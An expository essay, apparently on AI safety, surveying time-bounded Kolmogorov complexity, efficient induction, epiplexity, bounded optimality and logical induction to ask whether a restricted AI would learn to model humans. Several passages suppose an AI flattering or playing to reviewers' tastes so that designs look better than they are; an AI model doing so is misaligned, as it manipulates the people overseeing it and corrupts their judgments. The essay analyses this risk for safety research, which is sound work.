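$$K^t(x) = \min_p\,\{\ell(p) : U(p) \text{ prints } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\}$$

For the million bits above, $K^t$ is at most about 2,128 once $t$ is large enough to run the generator, but a program that short is hard to find. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, $K^t$ can be computed by running every short program for $t$ steps. This takes exponential time. A much faster method would break the generator by distinguishing its output from coin flips, since nearly every truly random string of a million bits has a $K^t$ close to a million.

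Limited computation may also break a rule that earlier arguments about information relied on. Without time limits, knowing $x$ saves about as many bits in describing $y$ as knowing $y$ saves in describing $x$. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) proves that one-way functions exist exactly when this symmetry fails, on average, for a version of $K^t$ that lets programs use random bits. If it fails, then knowing a lot about a group of engineers might make their papers easy to predict, while a reasoner working backwards from the papers might learn much less about the engineers.

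### Efficient induction without one-way functions

If one-way functions do not exist, a practical form of Solomonoff induction becomes possible. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) study a game in which Alice and Bob share a secret and exchange messages. Eve sees the messages but not the secret, and tries to imitate what comes next. Alice and Bob may change their behaviour as they go, but their programs must be fast. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that a single fast algorithm can do Eve's task for every such pair exactly when one-way functions do not exist (apart from a technicality about which input lengths count).

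The algorithm, *universal extrapolation*, goes back to a suggestion by Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin in 1990. One way to carry it out is as follows:

1. Define a function that takes a random string, runs it as a program for $t$ steps and returns the beginning of its output.
2. Invert this function on the data seen so far. The result is a program that would have printed them.
3. Let this program run on, and use what it prints next as the prediction.

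The second step has to choose almost evenly at random among all the programs that fit. The survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains why this is possible. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved that if every function that is fast to compute can be inverted, then it can also be inverted in this evenly random way. Shorter programs still turn up more often, as in Solomonoff's mixture.

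Eve needs surprisingly few observations. If the secret has $s$ bits, then up to a constant factor she needs

$$\frac{s}{\varepsilon^2\,\delta}$$

of them to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true probabilities at all but a fraction $\delta$ of moments. For a 1,000-bit secret, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, that is about a million.

In the later paper *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) make a stronger assumption, that a fast algorithm can approximate $K^t$ for every string. From this they get a predictor that works for any process with a short enough program, even if the process's secret wasn't drawn at random. The predictor runs in time polynomial in $t$, the running time of the process it predicts.

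The same paper proves, without any unproven assumption, that a fast algorithm can predict the next bit of a sequence well at most positions if and only if the sequence can be encoded in a total length close to its entropy. The encoding must proceed block by block, using only fast programs that can consult the earlier blocks. Hirahara and Nanashima also construct one family of algorithms that succeeds, to any fixed accuracy, wherever some fast predictor does, though they admit that it may be too slow to use.

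Cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist. If they are right, every fast learner fails to predict some process that a fast program could run, such as the generator above. According to Goldberg and colleagues, the most general learning problems are intractable under these cryptographic conjectures, while more restricted problems are more likely to have efficient algorithms. The existence of some unpredictable processes doesn't prove that people are unpredictable, and nobody has shown whether inferring human psychology from technical text is intractable or has an efficient algorithm.

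### Predicting labels without predicting the data

A learner may not need to predict everything it sees. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that receives $T$ items one at a time, labels each one yes or no, and then learns the correct label. For example, the items might be design proposals, and the labels whether a certain reviewer approves them. The items can depend on one another in arbitrarily complicated ways, but the labels must follow a rule that was fixed before the items appeared. The rule must also belong to a class with a small *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of items that rules in the class can label in every possible combination.

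The learner also has a simulator that produces unlabelled imitation sequences of items. The learner first draws a sample from the simulator, lists every way the rules in the class could label it, and builds one predictor for each labelling. As each real item arrives, it picks a predictor at random to follow, favouring those that have made fewer mistakes. If the simulator is exact and the VC dimension is $d$, the expected number of mistakes is on the order of $d \log T$, much as if the items had been independent.

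If no simulator is available, the learner can make one by running random programs. Such a simulator imitates every fast process to some degree, and Voitovych and colleagues prove that the learner then expects at most about

$$d\log T + d\,K^2\,2^{K}$$

mistakes, up to constant factors, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that generates the items within the time limit. For a fixed $d$, the running time is polynomial in $T$ and in the time limit, provided that the learner can quickly find a rule that fits any given labelled examples.

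One-way functions do not prevent this because the learner never has to work out which programs fit the items it has seen. Running random programs forward is easy, but finding the ones that match a given history is an inversion problem. Voitovych and colleagues note that, in the case of their universal simulator, this problem is hard under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The drawback is the factor $2^K$. For a 20-bit program and a VC dimension of 1, the second term is about 400 million, so the guarantee is not useful until the learner has seen more items than that. For a 1,000-bit program, the term exceeds $10^{300}$. Another version of the algorithm makes only on the order of $d\log T + dK$ mistakes, but takes time exponential in $T$.

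The assumption about labels also fits people poorly. A reviewer who notices that the AI is playing to their tastes may change their standards, and then the rule is no longer fixed. Having an approximately correct rule in the class may not be enough either. Voitovych and colleagues show that if the true rule lies outside the class, a learner with only this kind of simulator can do far worse than the best rule in the class, even for a class as simple as "yes above a certain threshold".

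### Structure and randomness for a limited observer

Finzi and colleagues ask how much a limited observer can learn from data, and separate this from how much the data merely surprise it. They consider every program $P$ that gives probabilities to the data $X$ and finishes within a time limit $T$, and choose the one with the smallest total of program length and expected log loss:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\,\big\{\,\ell(P) + \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(X)]\,\big\}$$

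The length of $P^*$ is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure worth learning at that level of computation. The expected loss of $P^*$ is the data's *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random. For the million pseudorandom bits, the time-bounded entropy is about a million and the epiplexity is almost nothing, because the best feasible program just models each bit as a fair coin flip. More computation can move bits from one part to the other.

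Nobody can search all programs for $P^*$, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the *loss curve*, which shows a network's loss on new data during training. The estimate is the area between this curve and the final loss. If a network trained on a billion words has an average loss of 5.2 bits per word during training and finishes at 5.0, the area is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. The reasoning is that those extra bits come from what the network had yet to learn. Finzi and colleagues call this estimate heuristic, partly because it relies on the symmetry of information, which can fail under time limits. It is typically several times larger than a more rigorous estimate, in which one network learns from another's output, but the two mostly rank data sets in the same order.

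Their experiments with *cellular automata* show how much depends on the observer. Each automaton is a row of cells with values of 0 or 1, and at every step a rule sets each cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits specify one. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

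| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The loss fell quickly and levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | The loss did not improve | High | Low |
| 54 | The loss kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

All three would be about equally easy for an ideal inducer, because each final row follows from the first by a rule that takes eight bits to state. They would also be easy for an ordinary program, since 48 steps on 64 cells require only 3,072 updates. These networks failed to learn Rule 30 because they had to produce the final row directly, without computing the steps in between. Their failure therefore doesn't show that the task is infeasible for every fast algorithm.

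A second pair of experiments tested whether networks could infer hidden causes. In one, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid the first few input cells. The networks learned to predict as well as possible, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if they were trying every combination. In the other, the networks saw sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol depended on the one before, and some of the probabilities were hidden. The networks learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence itself and came close to the best possible loss. The program that generated the data did no such estimating, so the networks learned a skill that was not in that program.

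### What a limited observer has to learn

An observer with enough computation can predict a complicated system by following its basic rules alone, but a limited observer may have to find concepts that those rules do not mention.

The standard example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Some patterns, called gliders, keep their shape and travel diagonally across the grid. An observer with unlimited computation can predict the grid a million steps ahead by applying the rules a million times. An observer with too little computation for this can still make fairly good predictions by spotting the gliders, working out where they are going and learning what happens when they collide. Its program is longer because it contains a catalogue of objects, but it runs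 much faster. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence.

Finzi and colleagues do have evidence from rule 54, which also produces moving patterns. They compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that could work through the intermediate rows. With little computation, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity at first rose as it learned more about the patterns. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because this network had found the short underlying rule. Finzi and colleagues consider this drop unusual. With natural data and realistic amounts of computation, they expect more computation to reveal more structure.

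An ideal inducer might predict physics papers by simulating their authors atom by atom, with nothing in its program that stands for a person. A system with limited computation cannot do that. If human traits affect its data enough to be worth predicting, some concept of people would help it do so. Limited computation may therefore push a restricted AI towards the sort of human model that Kumar and Garrabrant want to avoid. But transparency tools might find a compact concept that the system uses repeatedly more easily than people who exist only as arrangements of simulated atoms.

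### Could a real system simulate its way to humans?

Physicists already simulate small systems from basic laws, but doing so takes a lot of computation. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) report in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that a full simulation of one particle collision and the detector's response takes 1 to 10 seconds. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million collisions a second, so simulating one second of its operation would take a single processor between 1 and 13 years.

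The Earth is far larger, with about $10^{50}$ atoms, and following their motion takes around $10^{15}$ steps per simulated second. Simulating four billion years of evolution would therefore require about $10^{82}$ atomic updates. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ updates a second would need $10^{64}$ seconds, or more than $10^{46}$ times the age of the universe. This estimate ignores quantum effects, which would require more computation. It also assumes a single run, although evolution depends on chance. If 100 random bits had to take particular values for anything like humans to appear, it would take about $10^{30}$ runs on average.

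Even if one-way functions do not exist, Hirahara and Nanashima's 2025 algorithm gives no practical way to make predictions with the hypothesis that simulates a universe and locates the data inside it. The algorithm takes time polynomial in the running time of the process it predicts, which in this case is the simulation of a whole universe.

Approximation does not help much. Grosso and colleagues report that neural networks trained to imitate the output of collision simulations can be 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than the simulations themselves. The same gain would reduce $10^{64}$ seconds to $10^{59}$ at best, and the networks would first need examples of the simulation's output to train on. To save much more time, the reasoner would have to simulate cells, animals or societies instead of atoms. It would then have to discover the laws of animal behaviour, which physics papers do not contain.

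A restricted AI might discover some hidden facts by computation alone. Finzi and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules of chess already determine everything it found out, but a reasoner with limited computation has to work through their consequences to learn them. A restricted AI could similarly simulate simple agents that trade, cooperate and deceive one another, and learn which strategies tend to succeed. This would take little computation compared with simulating Earth. The simulations wouldn't show which of those strategies humans use, since many different kinds of agent can do well in the same game.

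### Traces that nobody encrypted

So to learn about humans from technical data, a reasoner with limited computation would have to rely on the traces humans left in it. The usual reply to the argument from infeasibility is that these traces are enough, because nobody encrypted them and the regularities of human behaviour may take as little computation to learn as the motion of gliders.

The first part of this reply is mostly right. The range of visible light, the habit of counting in tens and the length of author lists appear openly in the papers and take almost no computation to read. However, data can be hard to interpret even if nobody meant to hide anything. Rule 30 has no secret key, yet its inventor and others believe that running it backwards is hard. People guess one another's intentions from a few words within seconds, which makes human behaviour seem more like the sequences with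 hidden probabilities than like Rule 30. But people have brains that evolved among other people, and a lifetime of practice. Their success shows that the inference is feasible for someone who already has a good theory of people, which the restricted AI would lack.

Developers could also encrypt some of the traces, such as authors' names. Replacing each name with a *hash*, the output of a fixed public scrambling function, would give little protection. If there are only 10 million plausible names, anyone can hash them all in seconds and match the results. If the developers instead encrypt the names with a random 128-bit key and then destroy the key, no feasible reasoner can read them. An ideal inducer could still try every key and keep the one that produced plausible names. Developers who assumed an ideal inducer would therefore conclude that encryption was pointless, even though it would work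 well against any system that could be built. But encryption can only protect material that the AI doesn't need to understand, and most of the traces are in the text that the AI has to learn from.

How much computation it takes to learn the regularities depends on how much of the data they help predict. The networks that learned about rule 54 trained on 100 million tokens of rule 54 data and nothing else. If only 300 bits of a corpus depended on people, as in the earlier example, a theory of people would save almost nothing. But people wrote the papers, and their habits affect every sentence. If a better model of how authors argue saved just one bit per paper, it would save 10 million bits across 10 million papers, enough to offset the length of a theory more than a megabyte long. The savings would be far smaller in a corpus of formal proofs and raw instrument readings. For a limited learner,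 removing prose might therefore hide more about people than removing the topic of psychology.

The regularities worth learning are also not necessarily the ones that matter for safety. Epiplexity measures how much structure a system learns, and Finzi and colleagues stress that it does not measure whether the structure will help with any particular task. In one of their experiments, networks trained on chess games written with the final position before the moves acquired more structure than networks trained on games in the normal order. They were also better at judging who was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles. Similarly, a system could learn from papers how engineers defend a design, which would help somewhat in persuading an engineer to approve one. It would learn much less from the papers about how that engineer responds to flattery, fear or an apology.

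## What is rational for a reasoner with limited computation?

A chess program that searched every line to its end would find the best move in every position, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long and would lose every tournament game by running out of time. Russell and Subramanian use this example in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* to argue that perfect rationality is a poor standard for building programs, because no program can meet it. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several standards that a limited reasoner could meet.

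### Counting the cost of thinking

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, objected that real people and firms have limited time and limited ability to deliberate. He called for a theory of *bounded rationality* that accounts for these limits. Much of his work was about *satisficing*, in which a reasoner sets a score that counts as good enough (its aspiration level) and stops deliberating as soon as it finds an option that reaches it. In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good proposed *type II rationality*, in which a reasoner maximizes its expected score after subtracting a penalty for time and effort spent deliberating.

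Suppose an exact method finds an answer worth 99 points in ten seconds, a shortcut finds one worth 90 points in one second, and each second of computation subtracts 3 points. The exact method scores 99 − 30 = 69 points and the shortcut scores 90 − 3 = 87, so a type II reasoner uses the shortcut. The exact method would score higher only if each second subtracted less than 1 point.

If a satisficer tries the shortcut first and has an aspiration level of 85, it stops there and also gets 87 points. With an aspiration level of 95, it goes on to the exact method and gets 99 − 33 = 66 points, which is worse than using either method alone. Satisficing therefore depends on a well-chosen aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian think Simon's work describes many real reasoners well but did not produce a general theory of how to design one.

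Good's standard has a different weakness because choosing how to think also takes time. If the reasoner needs seven seconds to work out which method is better, it loses 21 points, while the right choice gains only 18. Russell and Subramanian point out that deciding how to deliberate is often harder than the original problem.

### Choosing a program

Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the situations it will meet:

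$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments, each with a probability. $V$ is the expected score, which depends on everything that happens while the program is still computing. A perfectly rational agent maximizes the same expected score over every rule for turning observations into actions, including rules that no program on $M$ could carry out in time.

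A machine with finite memory always has at least one bounded-optimal program, since it can hold only finitely many programs. A machine with eight megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits, can hold about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results at tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify which.

They do identify the best program for much simpler machines, which run a fixed sequence of methods and, when time runs out, give the best answer found so far. Their example is a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives. The table applies their formulas to the exact method and the shortcut, with a score of zero if no method has finished by the deadline.

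| Time pressure | Exact method only | Shortcut only | Shortcut, then exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each second costs 3 points | 69 | 87 | 66 |
| Deadline after 5 seconds | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Deadline at a random moment in the first 20 seconds | 49.5 | 85.5 | 89.6 |

Getting a quick answer first and then trying to improve it is the best of the three programs when the deadline is random, but the worst when the answer loses value with each second. The two methods and their answers are the same in both cases, so which program is rational depends on the time pressure in the environment.

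Which program is best also depends on the machine. If a machine has a built-in instruction for multiplying matrices, a program that uses it will beat one that does the multiplication step by step, though the second may be just as well designed. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, which ignores constant factors in speed, as computer scientists usually do when comparing algorithms. This standard discounts such hardware differences, but it is too lenient for some purposes. Levin search's slowdown of about $2^\ell$ is also a constant factor for a solution of fixed length, and it can make the search take longer than the age of the universe.

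Bounded optimality leaves out the work of finding the best program. An engineer, a training run or, for animals, evolution has to do that work in advance.

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar standard to people in what they call *resource-rational analysis*. They ask which mental strategy would make the best use of limited time and brainpower, and then test whether people use it. In a 2018 experiment with two colleagues, they had people estimate quantities by adjusting an initial guess. People usually adjust too little, which psychologists had taken as a sign of irrationality. The experimenters separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less when the time penalty was high and more when the error penalty was high, as they should if each further adjustment takes time. A bias that looks like a mistake by the standard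 of an ideal inducer can therefore be a sensible use of limited time.

### Uncertainty about what follows

These standards specify when a reasoner should stop thinking, but not what it should believe while its reasoning is incomplete. An ideal inducer avoids this problem because it works out every consequence of its hypotheses. A real reasoner could know the correct laws of physics without knowing whether they lead to creatures that enjoy flattery.

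Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what a known computation will produce. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains it with a computer whose program we know but whose output we cannot predict. We might not know the program's input, which could depend on a coin toss we did not see, and only observation can settle that kind of uncertainty. Or we might know the input but not have worked out the result. This second kind is logical uncertainty, and we can settle it by thinking.

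Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical claims that could be settled by calculation. Let $\phi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If $\phi$ is true, it follows from any other mathematical truth, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that if $A$ implies $B$, $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. So if $\phi$ is true, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated any digits.

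A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But a bookmaker who knows a mathematical fact that a reasoner doesn't can make a Dutch book against that reasoner, so nobody with limited computation can avoid every such loss. Garrabrant and colleagues instead ask that no bookmaker with limited computation can win an unlimited amount of money.

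### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents on day $n$ means the reasoner gives the sentence a 75% probability that day. A slow *deductive process*, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds to a list of proven sentences, $D_n$. *Traders* buy and sell shares at the market's prices. Each trader's strategy must come from an algorithm whose running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

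Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 by then and afterwards gains 50 cents a day forever. More generally, let $T_i$ be the trades on day $i$, and let $\mathbb{W}$ be any assignment of truth and falsehood to sentences that agrees with $D_n$ under the basic rules of "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if the set of possible values of its holdings,

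$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ agrees with } D_n \right\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. The trader can then make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount. The *logical induction criterion* is that no such fast trader exploits the market, and a reasoner that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

Traders must also respond gradually to prices, so that a tiny change in price cannot cause a large change in what they buy. Without this rule, the sentence "my price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because every trader should buy it at 49 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents, when it is false. With the rule, its price can settle near 50 cents. Putnam's diagonal argument produces sentences of the same kind, using a program that runs the predictor and then does the opposite of what it predicts. A logical inductor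 cannot predict such a program either, but it learns to be unsure about it.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from a logically uncertain reasoner. They built only two of them into the definition, that a computer can calculate the probabilities and that no efficient bettor can exploit them. The other ten follow. Among the results are these:

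- The price of every sentence converges, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. If a price rose and fell by a noticeable amount forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.
- Suppose a fast algorithm produces a sequence of theorems, and the proof of the $n$th takes far longer than $n$ days to find. The price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ still approaches $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who would come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.
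- If nobody can quickly predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
- In the limit, a logical inductor gives every finite string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives it. Given unlimited time, it therefore predicts data nearly as well as Solomonoff induction does, or better.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. On day $n$ it works as follows:

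1. It takes the first $n$ fast traders from a list of all of them and gives each a range of budgets, so that none can lose without limit.
2. It combines them into one "trading firm", in which traders further down the list have less weight.
3. It goes through possible price lists until it finds one at which the firm would gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true.

The firm therefore gains less than $1 in total over all days. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader can.

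The third step makes the algorithm unusable in practice. If the firm traded in 50 sentences and prices were in whole cents, there would be more than $10^{100}$ price lists to try. The guarantees also come without dates, and a faster search would not change that. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computer can calculate, for every theorem, a day after which its price is sure to stay above 99 cents, or any other chosen level short of $1. A computer that could do this could also decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which is impossible. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and note that it does not choose which questions to work on.

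Logical induction makes it plausible that a reasoner could learn what physics implies about living things without simulating a planet from start to finish. It could notice a pattern in easier cases and extend it, as Hardy did with Ramanujan's formulas. But a trader that bets on a pattern makes money only as the deductive process confirms cases of it. For a pattern such as "species that build laboratories seek approval", a restricted AI would have almost no confirmed cases, because it cannot finish even one simulation of evolution and its corpus contains the work of only one such species.

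### Does the unlimited ideal guide limited minds?

Some people who accept all these limits still think that the ideal inducer shows what limited minds are trying to do. *Against strong bayesianism* (Ngo, 2020) calls this view *strong Bayesianism*. It argues against the philosophical claim that Bayesian reasoning defines an ideal of rationality which should shape how we think about less capable agents, but it does not argue against Bayesian statistics.

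Ngo's main argument is that an idealized version of a process may be a different kind of thing from the process itself. The example is Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which is a gigantic lookup table. Suppose the table lists the best action for every sequence of observations lasting less than a million years. For a million years, Blockhead would behave exactly like a perfect superintelligence. Yet nobody would study it to understand advanced AI, because it does nothing that resembles reasoning. Ngo thinks the same is true of an ideal inducer, which simulates every possible universe and discards those that disagree with the data.

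In a dialogue in the same post, a literal-minded character tries to become more Bayesian. An ideal Bayesian never changes its mind because of old evidence, since it drew every conclusion from that evidence as soon as it saw it. It also gives weight to every far-fetched hypothesis and gains nothing by making predictions in advance. Her Bayesian friend tells her not to imitate any of this. Ngo concludes that people rely mostly on common sense when they apply the ideal, and that they should defend useful habits, such as starting from base rates, on their own merits.

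Several commenters replied that science depends on unrealistic limits. One compared Solomonoff induction to the Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine thermodynamics allows, which nobody can build but a good engine designer should know about. Another pointed out that Ngo's argument would also rule out linear approximations, the standard analysis of algorithms' running times, and thermodynamics itself. Ngo answered that it is surprising how well such limits work, and that each new use needs its own evidence. For example, the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in the limit are useless for matrices of any practical size.

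The comparison with engines supports using the ideal as an upper limit but not as a forecast. An engine that runs between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work, but we can't tell from this limit whether a particular engine achieves 20% or 40%. Physicists can also estimate how closely a finite system matches the ideal. Random fluctuations in a gas of $N$ molecules are typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the total, which is negligible for a litre of air. Nobody has a comparable formula for how far a reasoner is from the ideal inducer.

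The ideal can still help people find mistakes. One commenter described a company's spelling checker whose code multiplied a prior by the strength of the evidence, though nobody there remembered this. Earlier engineers had raised the two quantities to different powers because that seemed to fit the data best. The commenter could think of no good reason for the difference, and an investigation found that the engineers had tested the program partly on its own training data. Fixing this improved the results. The ideal was useful here because the program already had the form of a Bayesian calculation, which may not be true of minds in general.

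A more serious objection is that assuming unlimited computation leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue compares Solomonoff induction with sorting a list by trying every possible order. For 20 items there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, while merge sort, a standard method, needs at most 69 comparisons. With unlimited computation the two methods are equally good, so the assumption ignores the efficiency that makes merge sort clever. Another reader replied that even the wasteful method is progress for someone who did not know how to sort at all. That is a fair defence of Solomonoff induction as a definition of the problem, but not as a description of how a capable system would solve it.

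Larger computers do not remove the objection. A method that is unbeatable with unlimited computation can still do worse than another method on every computer anyone could build, if the other method makes better use of each step. The wasteful method would do perfectly well on a computer large enough to simulate our universe many times over, but the running times of Levin search show that no physically possible computer comes close. A good real reasoner would differ from a bad one in its skill at ignoring irrelevant details, reusing old results and deciding which hypotheses to consider, and assuming unlimited computation leaves these skills out.

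### What would a bounded-optimal system infer about humans?

Under bounded optimality, a system should work out something about people only if knowing it improves the system's results enough to justify the computation. Suppose a restricted AI designs circuits. Each second it spends checking the physics adds 5 points to a design's score, up to 12 seconds, when there is nothing left to check. If human reviewers score the designs, it can also spend 3 seconds predicting what they will like, which adds 8 points.

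| Who scores the design | Time per design | Score without modelling reviewers | Score with modelling reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic test | 10 seconds | 50 | 35 |
| Human reviewers | 10 seconds | 50 | 43 |
| Human reviewers | 20 seconds | 60 | 68 |

The best program models the reviewers only in the last case. The training corpus could be identical in all three cases, and an ideal inducer would then start with the same beliefs about the reviewers in each, so its posterior cannot show which of these systems would model people. The table also suggests that giving a system more computation can be risky even if its data and task stay the same, because once the system has done all the useful technical work, it can use the spare time to model people.

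The program's tasks include whatever its training rewards. If it learns by predicting papers, modeling the people who wrote them may be worth the computation even before it designs anything. Developers remove this reward if they train only on formal proofs, and they remove the reward for modeling human judges if they score designs automatically.

A bounded-optimal system may also learn about people without learning anything recognizable as psychology. If reviewers tend to approve designs with familiar layouts and round numbers, the simplest useful thing to learn is a rule that favours such designs. The rule takes almost no computation and contains no concept of a reviewer, but it would still make designs look better to reviewers than they are, which is the problem Kumar and Garrabrant hope to avoid by keeping human models out of the system. Someone who checked the system only for an explicit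 theory of human minds would miss the rule.

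## Do trained neural networks act like ideal inducers?

Algorithms that closely follow Solomonoff's formula are too slow to use. Trained neural networks are fast, and several researchers who worked on the theory of AIXI argue that training pushes these networks towards the formula, even though nobody writes it into them.

The claim that trained neural networks act like ideal inducers can mean three things. The first is that training rewards a network for predicting as a Bayesian mixture would. The second is that networks prefer simple explanations, much as the universal prior does. The third is that a good enough network will draw the same conclusions as an ideal inducer from the same data. Using Solomonoff induction to forecast what a real AI would infer about people requires the third claim, which has the least evidence.

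### From prediction to Bayesian updating

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called its *weights*. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce the log loss of the network's predictions. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, describe what happens when the training data come from many different sources:

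1. Draw a source $\tau$ at random, with probability $\psi(\tau)$.
2. Let the source generate a sequence of symbols.
3. Adjust the weights slightly so that the network would have predicted this sequence better.
4. Repeat with a new source, without ever telling the network which source it is.

The probability that this procedure presents the network with a sequence $x$ is

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\tau}\psi(\tau)\,p(x\mid\tau)$$

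which is a Bayesian mixture with the sources as hypotheses and $\psi$ as the prior. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to $x$, its expected log loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\left[-\log_2 \pi(x)\right]=H(\xi)+D(\xi\,\|\,\pi)$$

No predictor can reduce $H(\xi)$, the entropy of the sequences, so a network can lower its loss only by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(\xi\,\|\,\pi)$. This divergence is zero if $\pi$ equals $\xi$ and positive otherwise, so the network with the lowest possible loss predicts exactly as the mixture $\xi$ does.

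Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time. Then 50% of the sequences start with a head and 41% start with two, so a second head follows the first 82% of the time. A Bayesian who saw one head would be 90% sure that the coin favours heads, and so would also give the next head a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A network that learns the frequencies in its training data therefore updates its predictions as a Bayesian would, without explicit information about the two coins.

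After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new sequence only through its memory of the symbols it has processed so far. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. They also describe it as *amortized inference*, because most of the computation happens during training and the fixed network then gives an approximate answer in one pass.

The derivation assumes that the network can represent the mixture, that training finds the right weights, and that there are practically unlimited sequences to train on. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) makes explicit that if the set of sequences is fixed, the training loss is lowest for a network that reproduces them in their exact proportions, which amounts to memorizing them.

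Real networks never match the mixture exactly. The *approximation gap*, written $\eta$, is a network's extra expected log loss over the exact mixture, or $D(\xi\,\|\,\pi)$ in the formula above. Genewein and colleagues trace the gap to too few weights, too little data, and training that fails to find the best weights. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies how robust these learned predictors are.

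The prior in this derivation is the mix of sources that the developers trained the network on, not a weighting of programs by length. Training on physics papers, for example, rewards a network for weighting each kind of topic, argument and author by how often it appears in those papers. The objective matches Solomonoff's only if the training sequences come from random programs.

### Comparing networks with exact predictors

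For some simple sources, a computer can calculate the exact mixture, so researchers can measure how closely a network matches it. Genewein and colleagues review several such experiments, most of them by members of their own group.

In the simplest experiment, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs on flips of coins with different biases. An LSTM is a network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. The networks' predictions for new coins matched those of the exact Bayesian predictor, and their memory corresponded to the counts of heads and tails that the exact predictor keeps.

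A harder experiment used a coin whose bias changed without warning, so the predictor had to infer both the current bias and when it had last changed. Over 256 flips, the total regret of LSTMs and transformers differed from that of the exact algorithm by only about a hundredth of a bit. The networks also discarded their old estimates quickly after each change. But they had learned the prior of their training data, so networks trained on one pattern of change points did worse than the best possible predictor when the changes followed another pattern. The exact algorithm for the training pattern also did worse than the best possible predictor in that case.

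These results are good evidence for the same-objective claim because they show that ordinary training can find the Bayesian mixture that its objective rewards. But the researchers always chose sources simple enough for an exact algorithm to handle.

### Training on random programs

Running a universal machine many times on programs written by coin flips produces training sequences distributed according to Solomonoff's $M$. Some of these programs never stop, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limited their length, running time and output. They proved that the frequencies in the data converge to Solomonoff's probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, as these limits and the number of samples grow.

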